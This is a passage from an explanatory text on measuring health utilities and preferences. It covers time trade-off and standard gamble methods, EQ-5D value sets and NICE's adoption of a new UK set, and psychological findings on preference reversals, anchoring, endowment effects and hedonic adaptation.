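If 73% of people prefer health state A to B, A is about one unit above B on the scale estimated from their choices. To convert these units to utilities, the analyst has to tie the scale to death and full health, for example by including the length of life in each option. If full health is five units above being dead, one unit is worth 0.2 on a utility scale where being dead is 0 and full health is 1. So if B has a utility of 0.5, A has a utility of about 0.7.

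### States worse than death

Some people would rather die now than spend ten years in extreme pain and unable to wash or dress. The ordinary time trade-off can't give such a state a value, because they would prefer even zero years in full health.

The researchers who interviewed the UK public in 1993 used a different question for states worse than death. They offered a choice between immediate death and ten years of life that began in the bad state and ended with x years in full health. A person is indifferent when (10 − x)·u(h) + x = 0, so u(h) = −x/(10 − x). Someone who needs 7.5 healthy years to be indifferent values the state at −3. Someone who needs nine years and nine months values it at −39, enough to cancel out 39 people who think the state is as good as full health. The researchers therefore rescaled the negative answers to −x/10, which turned −3 into −0.75. Cheng, Li and Thakumar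 (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, note concerns that values just above and just below death weren't comparable in that study.

Newer surveys use the composite time trade-off, which keeps the ordinary question for states better than death and adds "lead time" for the others. The respondent compares ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state with x years in full health followed by death. Indifference gives 10 + 10u(h) = x, so

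**u(h) = x/10 − 1**

An answer of four years gives −0.6. The lowest possible value is −1, which means the respondent would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the bad ones. The design sets this limit, which would be −0.5 with only five years of lead time before ten years in the state.

The procedures can give quite different numbers for a person who satisfies all the QALY assumptions:

| Person's utility | 1993 question, unscaled | 1993 question, rescaled | Lead time |
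|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.38 | −0.6 |
| −3 | −3 | −0.75 | −1 |

Rescaling makes every state rated worse than death look less bad, whereas lead time distorts only the values below −1. These values matter because each extra year at −0.5 subtracts half a QALY, so a treatment that keeps patients alive in such a state counts as harming them, even if they are glad to be alive.

### Questionnaires and value sets

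Running a new survey for every illness would be slow and expensive, so researchers use questionnaires that describe patients' health with the same set of states, whatever the illness. The EQ-5D asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version, the EQ-5D-3L, has three levels of severity for each, which makes 243 possible states, and the newer EQ-5D-5L has five levels, which makes 3,125. In the newer version, state 21111 means slight problems with mobility and no other problems, and 55555 is the worst state. A value set assigns a utility to each state, so researchers can convert a patient's answers into a utility.

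The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 describes 972,000 states using eight attributes, including vision and hearing. Its values come from ratings and standard gambles by people in Hamilton, Ontario, combined in a multiplicative formula:

u = 1.371·(b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371

Each b is 1 when there is no problem. If one attribute's b falls to 0.8, utility drops from 1 to 0.73. If a second also falls to 0.8, utility drops from 0.73 to 0.51, a slightly smaller loss. As with Maya's pay and holiday, each attribute is worth more when the other is good.

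The EQ-5D has no question about sight. This could matter in a study like *Leber hereditary optic neuropathy*, which is about an inherited disease that damages vision. The researchers asked 362 members of the public in Britain and Ireland to rate descriptions of the disease on both questionnaires, and 120 of them then valued the descriptions by time trade-off.

Countries usually have their own value sets because their populations may care about different things. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria* gives the worst state a value of −0.733 and finds that pain or discomfort matters most.

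### How researchers built the new UK value set

Devlin and colleagues published the first five-level value set for England in *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018), using time trade-off and discrete choice answers from 996 people. Independent reviewers objected that many answers were values that are easy to reach, such as 0, 0.5 and 1, and that some respondents valued worse states above better ones. Devlin and colleagues rejected some of the criticisms. In its *Position statement*, NICE recommended against using the set and told companies to convert five-level answers to the old three-level values instead, although those values came from the 1993 interviews.

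Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023) set out the plan for a replacement in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life*, before publishing any results. They dropped the discrete choice tasks; much of the criticism had been about combining these with time trade-off answers. They also set quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and local deprivation, and divided the interviews among the four UK nations in proportion to population.

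The team selected 102 states, about 3% of the total. Eighty-six came from the standard international design, and the team added 16 that improved the model's predictions. Each participant valued ten states, including one mild state and the worst state.

Participants began by describing their own health on the questionnaire. They practised the time trade-off on a life with mobility problems that required a wheelchair, then on a second state, which let the interviewer demonstrate the version of the task they hadn't yet seen. They answered three more practice questions before the ten real ones. At the end, participants saw the ranking implied by their answers and marked any values they would now reconsider. The interviewer didn't ask those questions again, and the researchers excluded the marked answers.

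The protocol also required weekly checks on the interviewers. An interview got a red flag if any of these happened:

- The interviewer didn't explain the worse-than-death task in the first practice question.
- The first practice question took less than three minutes.
- The ten main questions took less than five minutes in total.
- The participant valued the worst state at least 0.5 above the state they valued lowest.

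If at least 40% of an interviewer's interviews had red flags, the team would drop that interviewer's data and provide more training. After a second failure, the team would remove the interviewer from the study. But the researchers planned to keep inconsistent answers that participants hadn't marked themselves, because experts disagree about how to distinguish unusual preferences from bad data. Removing every inconsistency would have made the data look cleaner, but it could have excluded the people who found the task hardest.

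*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 1,200 interviews, 1,102 of them by video. The interviews took place from January to September 2023, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary by ISPOR, the professional society for health economics.

The researchers then used regression to estimate values for all 3,125 states. In an additive model, each level of problem on each dimension takes a fixed amount off the value of full health, which is 1. If slight mobility problems took off 0.05 and moderate pain took off 0.08, a state with both would be worth 0.87. With five dimensions and four levels of problem on each, the model has 20 deductions to estimate. The chosen model, a random effects Tobit, also allows for some people giving consistently higher values than others. It treats an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower", since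 the lead-time task can't record lower values.

Most of the 3,125 values therefore depend on the assumption that deductions add up in the same way across states. Rowen and colleagues argued in the protocol that testing every possible interaction would require an unmanageable number of states. The older UK value set did include one interaction. It subtracted an extra 0.269 from any state with at least one extreme problem, which applied to 211 of its 243 states.

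The new values run from 1 down to −0.567, close to the minimum of −0.594 in the older UK set but much lower than the −0.285 in the 2018 set for England. States in between generally have higher values than in the older UK set, and Biz, Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, put the average across all states at 0.322, compared with 0.137. Anxiety or depression and usual activities also have more weight than before.

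### What the change means for treatments

NICE adopted the new value set on 27 August 2026 for its standard analyses of treatments for adults. Companies that have only three-level data must convert it to the new values. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), the evidence review behind the change, argues that the new values better reflect what people care about today. NICE said it would not reopen past decisions solely because of the change.

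Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 past decisions with the new values, with these median results:

| Treatment | Decisions | Change in extra QALYs | Change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, extends life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, doesn't extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

This happens because the new values are higher and closer together for most of the states in these analyses. Suppose the value of untreated patients' health rises from 0.50 on the old scale to 0.62 on the new one, and that of treated patients from 0.70 to 0.75. A £30,000 treatment that improves health for ten years now adds 1.3 QALYs instead of 2, so its cost per QALY rises from £15,000 to about £23,100. Another £30,000 treatment, which gives patients two more years of life at the treated level, now adds 1.5 QALYs instead of 1.4, so its cost per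 QALY falls from about £21,400 to £20,000.

NICE acknowledges that people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis are among those who could lose out, but warns that the figure for treatments that don't extend life comes from only 11 decisions. Most of those treatments already added very few QALYs, so a small price cut could offset much of the change. The industry is more concerned. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry examined 71 past appraisals and found that patients could lose access to some medicines.

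An average can hide these differences. Cheng and colleagues applied both five-level value sets to questionnaires from 7,169 people in the Health Survey for England. The mean was 0.891 with the new UK set and 0.885 with the 2018 set for England. But among people who described their health as very bad, the means were 0.243 and 0.313 respectively. Converting the same answers to the old three-level scale, as NICE previously required, gave an overall mean of 0.833. No independent measure of health utility exists that could show which set is most accurate.

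### Why standard gamble and time trade-off scores differ

Standard gambles usually give higher scores than time trade-offs for the same state, as Maya's 0.8 and 0.7 illustrate. One reason is that the time trade-off formula gives every year equal weight. If Maya values later years less than earlier ones, she will give up more of them, and the formula will give the state too low a score.

Wakker and Deneffe's data give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Their subjects' average answers put the halfway point in utility between 6 and 31.5 years at 17.0 years, which fits a power curve with an exponent of about 0.65. If someone with that curve judges ten years in a state to be as good as seven years in full health, the state has a utility of 0.7⁰·⁶⁵, or about 0.79. The standard gamble avoids this problem because both the state and full health last ten years.

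Probability weighting and loss aversion bias the standard gamble in the opposite direction. Correcting for both with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters lowers the utility inferred from Maya's answer from 0.8 to about 0.51.

Together, these effects can produce a very large gap between the two methods' scores. Suppose the state's true utility is 0.7. On the figures above, the person would trade ten years in that state for 5.8 years in full health, a time trade-off score of 0.58, but would ask for about a 93% chance of full health in a standard gamble, a score of 0.93. The usual gap is probably smaller, since the standard correction was too strong for many questions in the experiments described earlier. Loss aversion can also raise time trade-off scores, because people may treat the years they give up as a loss.

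Some people won't give up any time in a time trade-off, which gives the state a score of 1. They may not mind the state, may mind it too little to give up even the smallest amount of time offered, or may object to trading away life. If 30 out of 100 people refuse because they object to the trade and the rest give an average of 0.85, the overall average is almost 0.90. People can also refuse any risk of death in a standard gamble, so neither method avoids the problem.

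### Are the scores really utilities?

The standard gamble is the best-justified measure of utility in the strict sense, although probability weighting and loss aversion distort its scores. Time trade-off scores are utilities only if each extra year of life is worth the same. Ratings and ordinary discrete choices between states don't measure attitudes to risk.

This matters most when the scores guide a decision for one patient. Suppose an operation has a 75% chance of curing Maya's condition and a 25% chance of killing her. She should have the operation according to her time trade-off score of 0.7, but not according to her standard gamble score of 0.8. A doctor should ask her about the risk itself before relying on either score, and certainly before relying on an average from a value set.

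There is a better case for using time trade-off scores in public decisions. NICE has to decide how much longer life is worth compared with better health, and people answer the same question in a time trade-off. Maya's dislike of gambling with her life may also be irrelevant when a health service treats thousands of people and can predict roughly how many will benefit.

Even without risk, the time trade-off isn't a neutral measure of welfare. It undervalues health for people who care less about later years, and its average combines answers from people who may disagree completely about which problems are worst. Cheng and colleagues also cite critics who doubt that such surveys justify adding one person's QALYs to another's. Setting full health at 1 and death at 0 for everyone makes the addition possible, but respondents' answers don't show that a healthy year is worth the same to each of them.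 Health agencies can defend this common scale on grounds of fairness, since it gives a healthy year the same weight whoever lives it.

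## How the wording and setting of a question change the answer

The interviewers who collected the UK value set all followed one protocol, so their respondents' answers are comparable. But the protocol can't show whether people would have given the same values if asked different questions. Psychologists have found many cases in which seemingly irrelevant changes to a question change people's answers. The best-studied case involves two simple bets.

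### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

- The *P bet* gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The *$ bet* gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

People sometimes choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, which decision theorists call a preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between the bets in 12 pairs. Each pair had a P bet, which offered a high chance of winning a small amount, and a $ bet, which offered a lower chance of winning more. The two bets were worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94 in one pair. After about an hour of other work, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In the six pairs for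 which the paper gives results, the students had chosen the P bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the $ bet.

No utility function fits both choosing the P bet and pricing the $ bet higher. A person's lowest selling price for a bet is its certainty equivalent, so the utility of that price equals the bet's expected utility. Choosing the P bet means EU(P) > EU($), but pricing the $ bet higher means EU($) > EU(P), as long as more money is better. Probability weighting doesn't remove the contradiction, because a person with fixed decision weights would apply the same weights to each bet in both tasks.

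Lichtenstein and Slovic ran two more experiments. One used buying prices, and the other used real money, with a roulette wheel to settle the bets.

| Students | Price | Stakes | Chose P, priced $ higher | Chose $, priced P higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

Reversals were rarer with buying prices than with selling prices. Yet in theory, a consistent person could produce reversals only with buying prices, because paying for a bet lowers every prize by the price.

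Random mistakes alone can't explain the results. Suppose a fraction p of the students truly prefer the P bet, and students misreport their preference at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. To match the first experiment, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but its maximum is 0.25.

The 14 students who played for real money had long instructions and practice rounds. They made every choice and named every price three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the third time. Afterwards, the experimenter explained the inconsistency to 11 of them and urged them to resolve it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more changed only after the experimenter showed how someone could exploit them. For example, a student might price the $ bet at $6 and the P bet at $4, but prefer to play the P bet. The experimenter sells him the $ bet for $6, swaps it for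 the P bet and buys that back for $4. The student has lost $2 and has no bet, so the experimenter can repeat the trades. The other two students understood this and still refused to change anything.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless experiments had produced the effect, and designed their own in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. When the bets were hypothetical, students who chose the P bet priced the $ bet higher 56% of the time. With real money, the figure rose to 70%. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average, so inexperience with gambling probably doesn't explain them.

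### Why prices and choices differ

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards. The P bet needs hardly any adjustment, but the $ bet needs a large one, and people don't adjust enough. In the first experiment, students on average priced the $ bets at $3.56 more than they were worth and the P bets at 7 cents less. A choice has no such starting point, since people can compare the bets feature by feature.

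The experiment with buying prices supports this. Across its 49 pairs of bets, the more the $ bet's prize exceeded the P bet's, the more students priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of 0.55). The size of the prizes was unrelated to which bet they chose. Their choices were related to the possible losses, which did not affect how they priced one bet relative to the other.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, first published in 1988, proposed a general theory of this, in which the weight people give to each feature of an option depends on the kind of answer they are asked for. A simplified version that ignores the losses shows how this produces a reversal. Each bet gets a score of pᵃ × x, where p is the chance of winning, x is the prize and a is the weight on probability. The P bet has three times the chance of winning and the $ bet has four times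 the prize, so the P bet scores higher when 3ᵃ is more than 4, or when a is above about 1.26. Someone whose a is 1.5 when choosing and 1 when naming a price will choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet.

The theory also covers decisions without gambles. Tversky and colleagues described two road safety programmes, one that would cut annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million and one that would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same information with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally good. Only about 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. An agency could therefore justify either programme by choosing how to ask the question.

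Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) compared ratings of how attractive gambles were with the prices people would pay for them. The results didn't fit contingent weighting. They proposed that the form of the question changes how people combine the features, for example whether they add or multiply them, not just how much weight each feature gets. If they are right, an analyst can't convert prices into choices by adjusting a single weight.

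People don't always make the same choice twice, so some apparent reversals could come from chance. Collins and James (2015) explain reversals by combining randomness in choice with the effect of the response mode. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) allowed for randomness and still found that choices and valuations disagreed. Choices and valuations were each orderly on their own, which makes it harder to dismiss either as noise.

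### Adding an option

If a person has a utility function for meals and prefers salmon to steak, adding dishes to the menu won't change that preference. In *Rational inference of relative preferences*, Srivastava and Schrater discuss a thought experiment by Luce and Raiffa in which it does change. A diner picks salmon over steak, then switches to steak when the waiter mentions that there are also frog legs. This may be sensible if a restaurant that serves frog legs probably has a good chef, who can be trusted with a steak. The diner's outcomes include how good each dish would be, and the longer menu gave him evidence about that.

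That explanation is less convincing when the new option is a worse version of an old one. Market researchers find that such a decoy can make people more likely to choose the option it resembles. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered one group a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. They offered a second group the same two options plus a less attractive pen. Only 2% took the worse pen, but the share who took the elegant one rose to 46%. If everyone had a fixed ranking, adding an option could not have raised that share.

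With just over 100 people in each group, a ten-point difference could be chance, though other researchers have found the effect with many products. The effect seems to depend on how the experimenter presents the products. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in 2014 that it mostly disappeared when people saw pictures of the products instead of numbers describing them. Decision analysts usually ask questions that consist of numbers, so the effect may still influence the answers they get.

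### Irrelevant numbers and the order of questions

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, such as wine and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing that they might really have to buy one of the products. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16.

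Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They knew which one they preferred but had little idea what either was worth to them. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people fit their later answers to their first one, which makes the whole set look consistent. Consistency checks can't detect the influence of the starting number. A respondent who remembers her first answer and reasons well from it could satisfy every axiom, although a different starting number would have given her a different utility function.

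The first sum people consider seems to affect their answers most. In another experiment, people listened to three unpleasant sounds. After each one, the experimenters asked whether they would hear it again for a particular sum, and then asked for the lowest payment they would accept. By the third sound, everyone had considered 10, 50 and 90 cents, but those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had started with 90 asked for 63.

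It isn't clear how much anchoring affects answers to utility questions. Ariely and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment by Johnson and Schkade, in which asking people whether a lottery's certainty equivalent was above or below some number shifted the certainty equivalent they then gave. But when Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the anchoring procedure in 2012, they found only very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. An analyst probably shouldn't expect a threefold difference like the one for the keyboard.

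### Too little attention to quantity

People often state nearly the same value for very different amounts of a good. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Critics pointed out that the questionnaire also described these numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of all the birds, so respondents may have thought of all three as very few.

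An experiment by Ariely and colleagues avoids that ambiguity because the participants had heard a sample of what they were valuing. Ninety students stated the lowest payment they would accept to listen to an unpleasant noise for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. One group started with the shortest duration and the other with the longest.

| Length of noise | Group that began with the shortest | Group that began with the longest |
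|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

In their first answers, people wanted $3.78 to listen to 100 seconds of noise and $5.16 for 600 seconds, so six times as much noise raised the price by only 37%. Prices varied more with length once people had other lengths to compare. In the group that began with the longest noise, the price for 600 seconds was more than two and a half times the price for 100. The order also mattered a great deal, with one group wanting $5.56 for 300 seconds and the other accepting $3.65.

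A number can be hard to judge by itself even when it matters. Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment with two political candidates, one with a clean record who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one with a conviction for drunk driving who would bring 5,000. People who judged one candidate at a time favoured the one with the clean record, but people who saw both preferred the one who would bring more jobs.

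This is a reason to show respondents several quantities together. But doing so also suggests to them that quantity should matter, so a steeper curve isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Buying and selling prices

Owners tend to ask more for a thing than other people will pay for it, a pattern many researchers call the endowment effect. In an experiment published in 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to half the students in a class. The median owner wanted $5.25 for the mug, while the median buyer offered no more than $2.75. Owning a mug makes someone slightly richer, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. Kahneman and his colleagues attributed the gap to loss aversion, since owners think of giving up the mug as a loss.

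In *Expected Utility and the Endowment Effect*, Morrison (2000) looked for the same effect in standard gambles. She asked 28 students to imagine that they would certainly suffer a serious injury unless they accepted a treatment that would either cure or kill them. They stated the chance of a cure at which they found it hardest to decide. A week later, she offered them a choice between the injury and the treatment with that chance of a cure. For paralysis of all four limbs, 18 preferred the treatment, three preferred the injury and seven were indifferent. If the earlier answers had been true indifference points, about equal numbers should have preferred each option.

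This fits Hershey and Schoemaker's explanation that people treat the sure outcome in such questions as already theirs. Morrison ran similar comparisons for certainty equivalents, where students started with the gamble. Altogether, 10 of her 12 comparisons showed a significant pattern in the direction an endowment effect predicts, though the sample was small.

Others think the gap between buying and selling prices comes from confusion about the experiment. People are used to bargaining, where sellers should start high and buyers low, and may carry this habit into experiments whose rules reward honesty. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, combined all the precautions that earlier experimenters had used separately. The gap disappeared when they kept answers anonymous, used a pricing procedure that rewards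 honest answers, and trained people extensively in it before collecting any prices.

The gap between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to give it up has reappeared in later work. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) reported that unpublished data from Plott and Zeiler's 2005 study showed a persistent gap for lotteries. They repeated the experiment and again found a gap for lotteries but not for mugs. The lottery result matters more here because utility questions mostly involve lotteries. In their reply, Plott and Zeiler (2011) said that the mug results still contradict the endowment effect and that the lottery gaps are associated with unstable attitudes towards uncertainty. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, failed to replicate the 2005 result. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* analysed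 only people who had clearly understood the pricing procedure and found that confusion about it didn't account for the gap.

Some of the gap between people's buying and selling prices may come from their not knowing what a thing is worth to them. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* argues this from theory and a laboratory experiment. Suppose Maya thinks a lottery ticket could be worth anything from £300 to £450 to her. She might refuse to pay more than £300 for it or sell it for less than £450, to avoid a trade she would regret. Neither price is then her certainty equivalent, and she may not have an exact one.

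### Do people have preferences before anyone asks?

Slovic and many other psychologists conclude that people often construct their preferences while answering. On this view, Maya works out the value of a lottery from whatever the question makes salient, such as the size of the prize or a number she has just seen, rather than recalling it from memory. A different question can therefore lead to a different preference. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that some people don't know whether an experience is good or bad even after trying a sample of it. An analyst questioning such a person couldn't be sure whether the experience's utility should be above or below that of doing nothing.

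Plott proposed an alternative in 1996, the discovered preference hypothesis. He suggested that people have stable preferences, but that their first responses to an unfamiliar task don't reflect those preferences well. In his view, people find out what they want through practice, feedback and real incentives, and their answers become stable. If so, most of the evidence in this section comes from people who were still learning what they wanted.

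Market experiments give some support for this. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Cox and Grether found that preference reversals became less common with repetition, feedback and auctions. But stable bids alone don't show that people have discovered a preference, because bidders may just copy the prices they see. A better test is to give groups different starting numbers and see whether they end up at the same price.

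Ariely and colleagues held auctions in which people bid the payment they would accept to hear an unpleasant sound. Groups of six to eight people bid in nine auctions. In each one, the three lowest bidders heard the sound and received the fourth-lowest bid. Before the auctions, some groups had considered hearing the sound for 10 cents and others for $1. Bids converged within each group, but not between the 10-cent and $1 groups. The average payment was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the $1 groups. People had learned from the auctions what others in their group would accept, but those others had seen the same irrelevant number.

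Nine auctions in 25 minutes may be too few to learn from, and nobody has much reason to learn the price of an unpleasant noise. People surely know more about the value of their regular commute. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, write that most researchers take a middle position, that people construct preferences in a new area and these become more stable with experience. That seems the most reasonable view. Nearly all the students whose prices depended on their social security numbers still valued the keyboard above the trackball and the highly rated wine above the lower-rated one, so their preferences weren't entirely arbitrary. But an analyst usually wants utilities for rare and important outcomes, such as paralysis or a change of career, which people have had the least practice valuing.

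### How to ask

Questions should state what the respondent starts with. The analyst can keep the sure outcome from feeling like a possession by describing it and the gamble as two options the person doesn't have yet, then asking which they would take. No wording is completely neutral. If the real decision involves giving something up, the analyst should say so and ask whether the person would want the loss to count.

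The analyst should take the same care with the list of options. A client choosing between two jobs should know whether other offers are likely, since a longer list can change both what she learns and how she compares the jobs. The analyst can ask her to compare the jobs with and without a clearly worse third offer. If her preference changes, she should try to explain what she learned from the third offer. If she learned nothing from it, the change is a reason to distrust her first comparison.

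An analyst should usually ask for the kind of answer that the decision requires. That means asking for choices to predict which bet someone will play, and for prices to predict what someone will charge for a bet. This rule isn't enough when the analyst is giving advice, because the client may later regret a choice that gave too much weight to one feature. In the road safety example, an official choosing a programme would do well to fill in the missing cost too, and then decide whether saving 70 more lives is worth $43 million.

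The analyst should vary the order of the questions and the starting values. In a survey, the analyst can assign these at random and compare the groups to see how much they matter. Averaging the groups doesn't produce a correct value, though, because the average still depends on which starting values the analyst picked. With a single client, the analyst can approach the indifference point from above and below. To value Maya's coin flip between £0 and £1,000, the analyst might offer a sure £800, then £100, then £700, then £200. If she can't decide anywhere between £350 and £450, it is better to record that range than to press her for a number. The analyst should also record the order and wording of the questions, because if the answers are pooled without that record, nobody can later separate the effects of order and wording from her preferences.

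Asking for the same preference in two ways is the most useful check, if the questions really differ. A client who has priced two gambles can choose between them a week later, when she is less likely to remember her prices and match them. If the answers conflict, the analyst should show her both and explain what each implies. But in Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews, nine of the 11 students changed their answers as the experimenter became increasingly directive, so some may only have wanted the interview to end. An analyst who wants to know what the client thinks should let her leave the conflict unresolved.

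## What people can judge only from experience

Improving a question doesn't help if respondents lack the information they need to answer it. Suppose an interviewer asks Maya to value life on haemodialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. If she doesn't know that most patients spend about three hours on the machine three times a week and follow a strict diet, the interviewer can quickly tell her. But she could know all this and still have no idea how she would feel about that life after three years, because she has never experienced it. Her answer may also depend on her bodily state, for instance if she feels sick during the interview, and a fuller description can't prevent that.

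### When patients and the public value the same illness

If familiarity matters, patients should value their illness differently from people who have only read about it. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) cites a 1978 study in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39.

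The average gap is smaller. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) combined 30 studies and found that patients' values were higher by a fifth of a standard deviation. In time trade-offs the difference was 0.05, or half a QALY over ten years. Standard gambles showed almost no difference, perhaps because reluctance to gamble pushes everyone's answers towards 1.

Whether the patients were valuing their own health or a written description mattered more. The gap was 0.67 standard deviations when they valued their own health, compared with 0.14 when both groups valued a description. The descriptions may therefore leave out much of what patients know about their own lives, while having an illness may do little to change how people read a description of it. But only six of the 40 comparisons involved patients' own health, and the contrast was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

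Reviewers disagree about whether patients and the general population value health differently. Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006), in *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, combined 33 articles and found no significant difference, even when patients valued their own health. Peeters suggests that newer studies explain part of the disagreement, and that the earlier analysis may have gone wrong by including several results from the same respondents.

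For pain, patients can give lower values than the public does, rather than higher ones. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, asked 2,656 internet users to value mild or severe chronic pain by time trade-off. People in severe pain gave both descriptions lower values than people without pain did. The researchers had predicted this because they thought outsiders underestimate the severity of conditions they can't see. An analyst therefore can't correct the public's values by raising them all by the same amount.

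Patients and the public may also use the numbers differently. According to *It must be awful for them*, raters' own health affects how sharply they distinguish between mild and severe conditions, so two people could agree about what an illness is like and still give it different scores.

### Adaptation and mistaken forecasts

Riis and colleagues avoided some of these problems by measuring mood directly. They matched 49 dialysis patients with 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, and rated how they had felt just before each beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). They then estimated their mood in a typical week and in imagined circumstances.

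| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate of a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Estimate for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimate for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | |

Healthy people thought dialysis would lower their mood by about one point, from 0.67 to −0.38. The measured difference between healthy people and dialysis patients was 0.13, small enough to be due to chance. The patients had apparently adapted. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic adaptation*, define such adaptation as a weakening of the feelings that good or bad circumstances produce.

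The patients also overestimated the effect of their illness. They thought they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, but the healthy people averaged only 0.83. The patients knew from experience what living with the illness was like, but not how much happier they would have been without it. A time trade-off requires people to make that comparison, so even patients may base their answers on a mistaken idea of full health.

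Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, though those who declined reported a similar average mood on a questionnaire. Patients might also say "very pleasant" for a feeling that healthy people would call slightly pleasant. Riis and colleagues doubt this because they had found an even larger gap between the two groups' ratings on scales with clearly defined points.

Psychologists call predictions of one's own feelings affective forecasts, and have found similar errors elsewhere. In a 1998 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, young academics expected that being refused a permanent post would make them unhappy for years, but those who had been refused one were about as happy as those who had succeeded. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of this error arises because people predict how they will feel about an event, but researchers later ask them how they feel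 in general. The dialysis study is less open to this objection because all its questions were about mood over a whole week, although the imagined scenario still drew attention to dialysis.

### Hunger, pain and craving

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen reported in 1998 what happened when office workers in Amsterdam chose a snack for the following week. The options were healthy, such as fruit, or unhealthy, such as chocolate bars. Some workers chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungry, and the snack would arrive at one of those two times. These are the percentages who chose an unhealthy snack:

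| When choosing | Expected to be hungry at delivery | Expected to be full at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

It makes sense to order a different snack for a time when you expect to be hungry. But workers ordering a snack for the following week were also about 20 percentage points more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they were hungry when they chose than if they were full, although that hunger would be gone by the time they ate.

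People in a calm state underestimate how much hunger, pain or craving will change what they want, and people in such a state have trouble imagining that it will pass. The economist George Loewenstein calls this a hot-cold empathy gap. In an experiment that Michael Sayette and colleagues published in 2008, smokers predicted how much money they would want for putting off a cigarette during a later craving. Those who weren't craving a cigarette when they made the prediction underestimated the amount.

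It isn't obvious which state produces the right answer. In 1984 Jay Christensen-Szalanski reported asking women about anaesthesia before, during and after childbirth. A month beforehand, they tended to prefer to avoid it. During active labour they wanted it, and a month after the birth they again preferred to avoid it. The women in labour knew best how much it hurt, but the pain may have left them little attention for anything else they cared about. An analyst can ask in both states and record which answer came from which. A woman deciding in advance can also say whether a change of mind during labour should count.

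### Described and sampled risks

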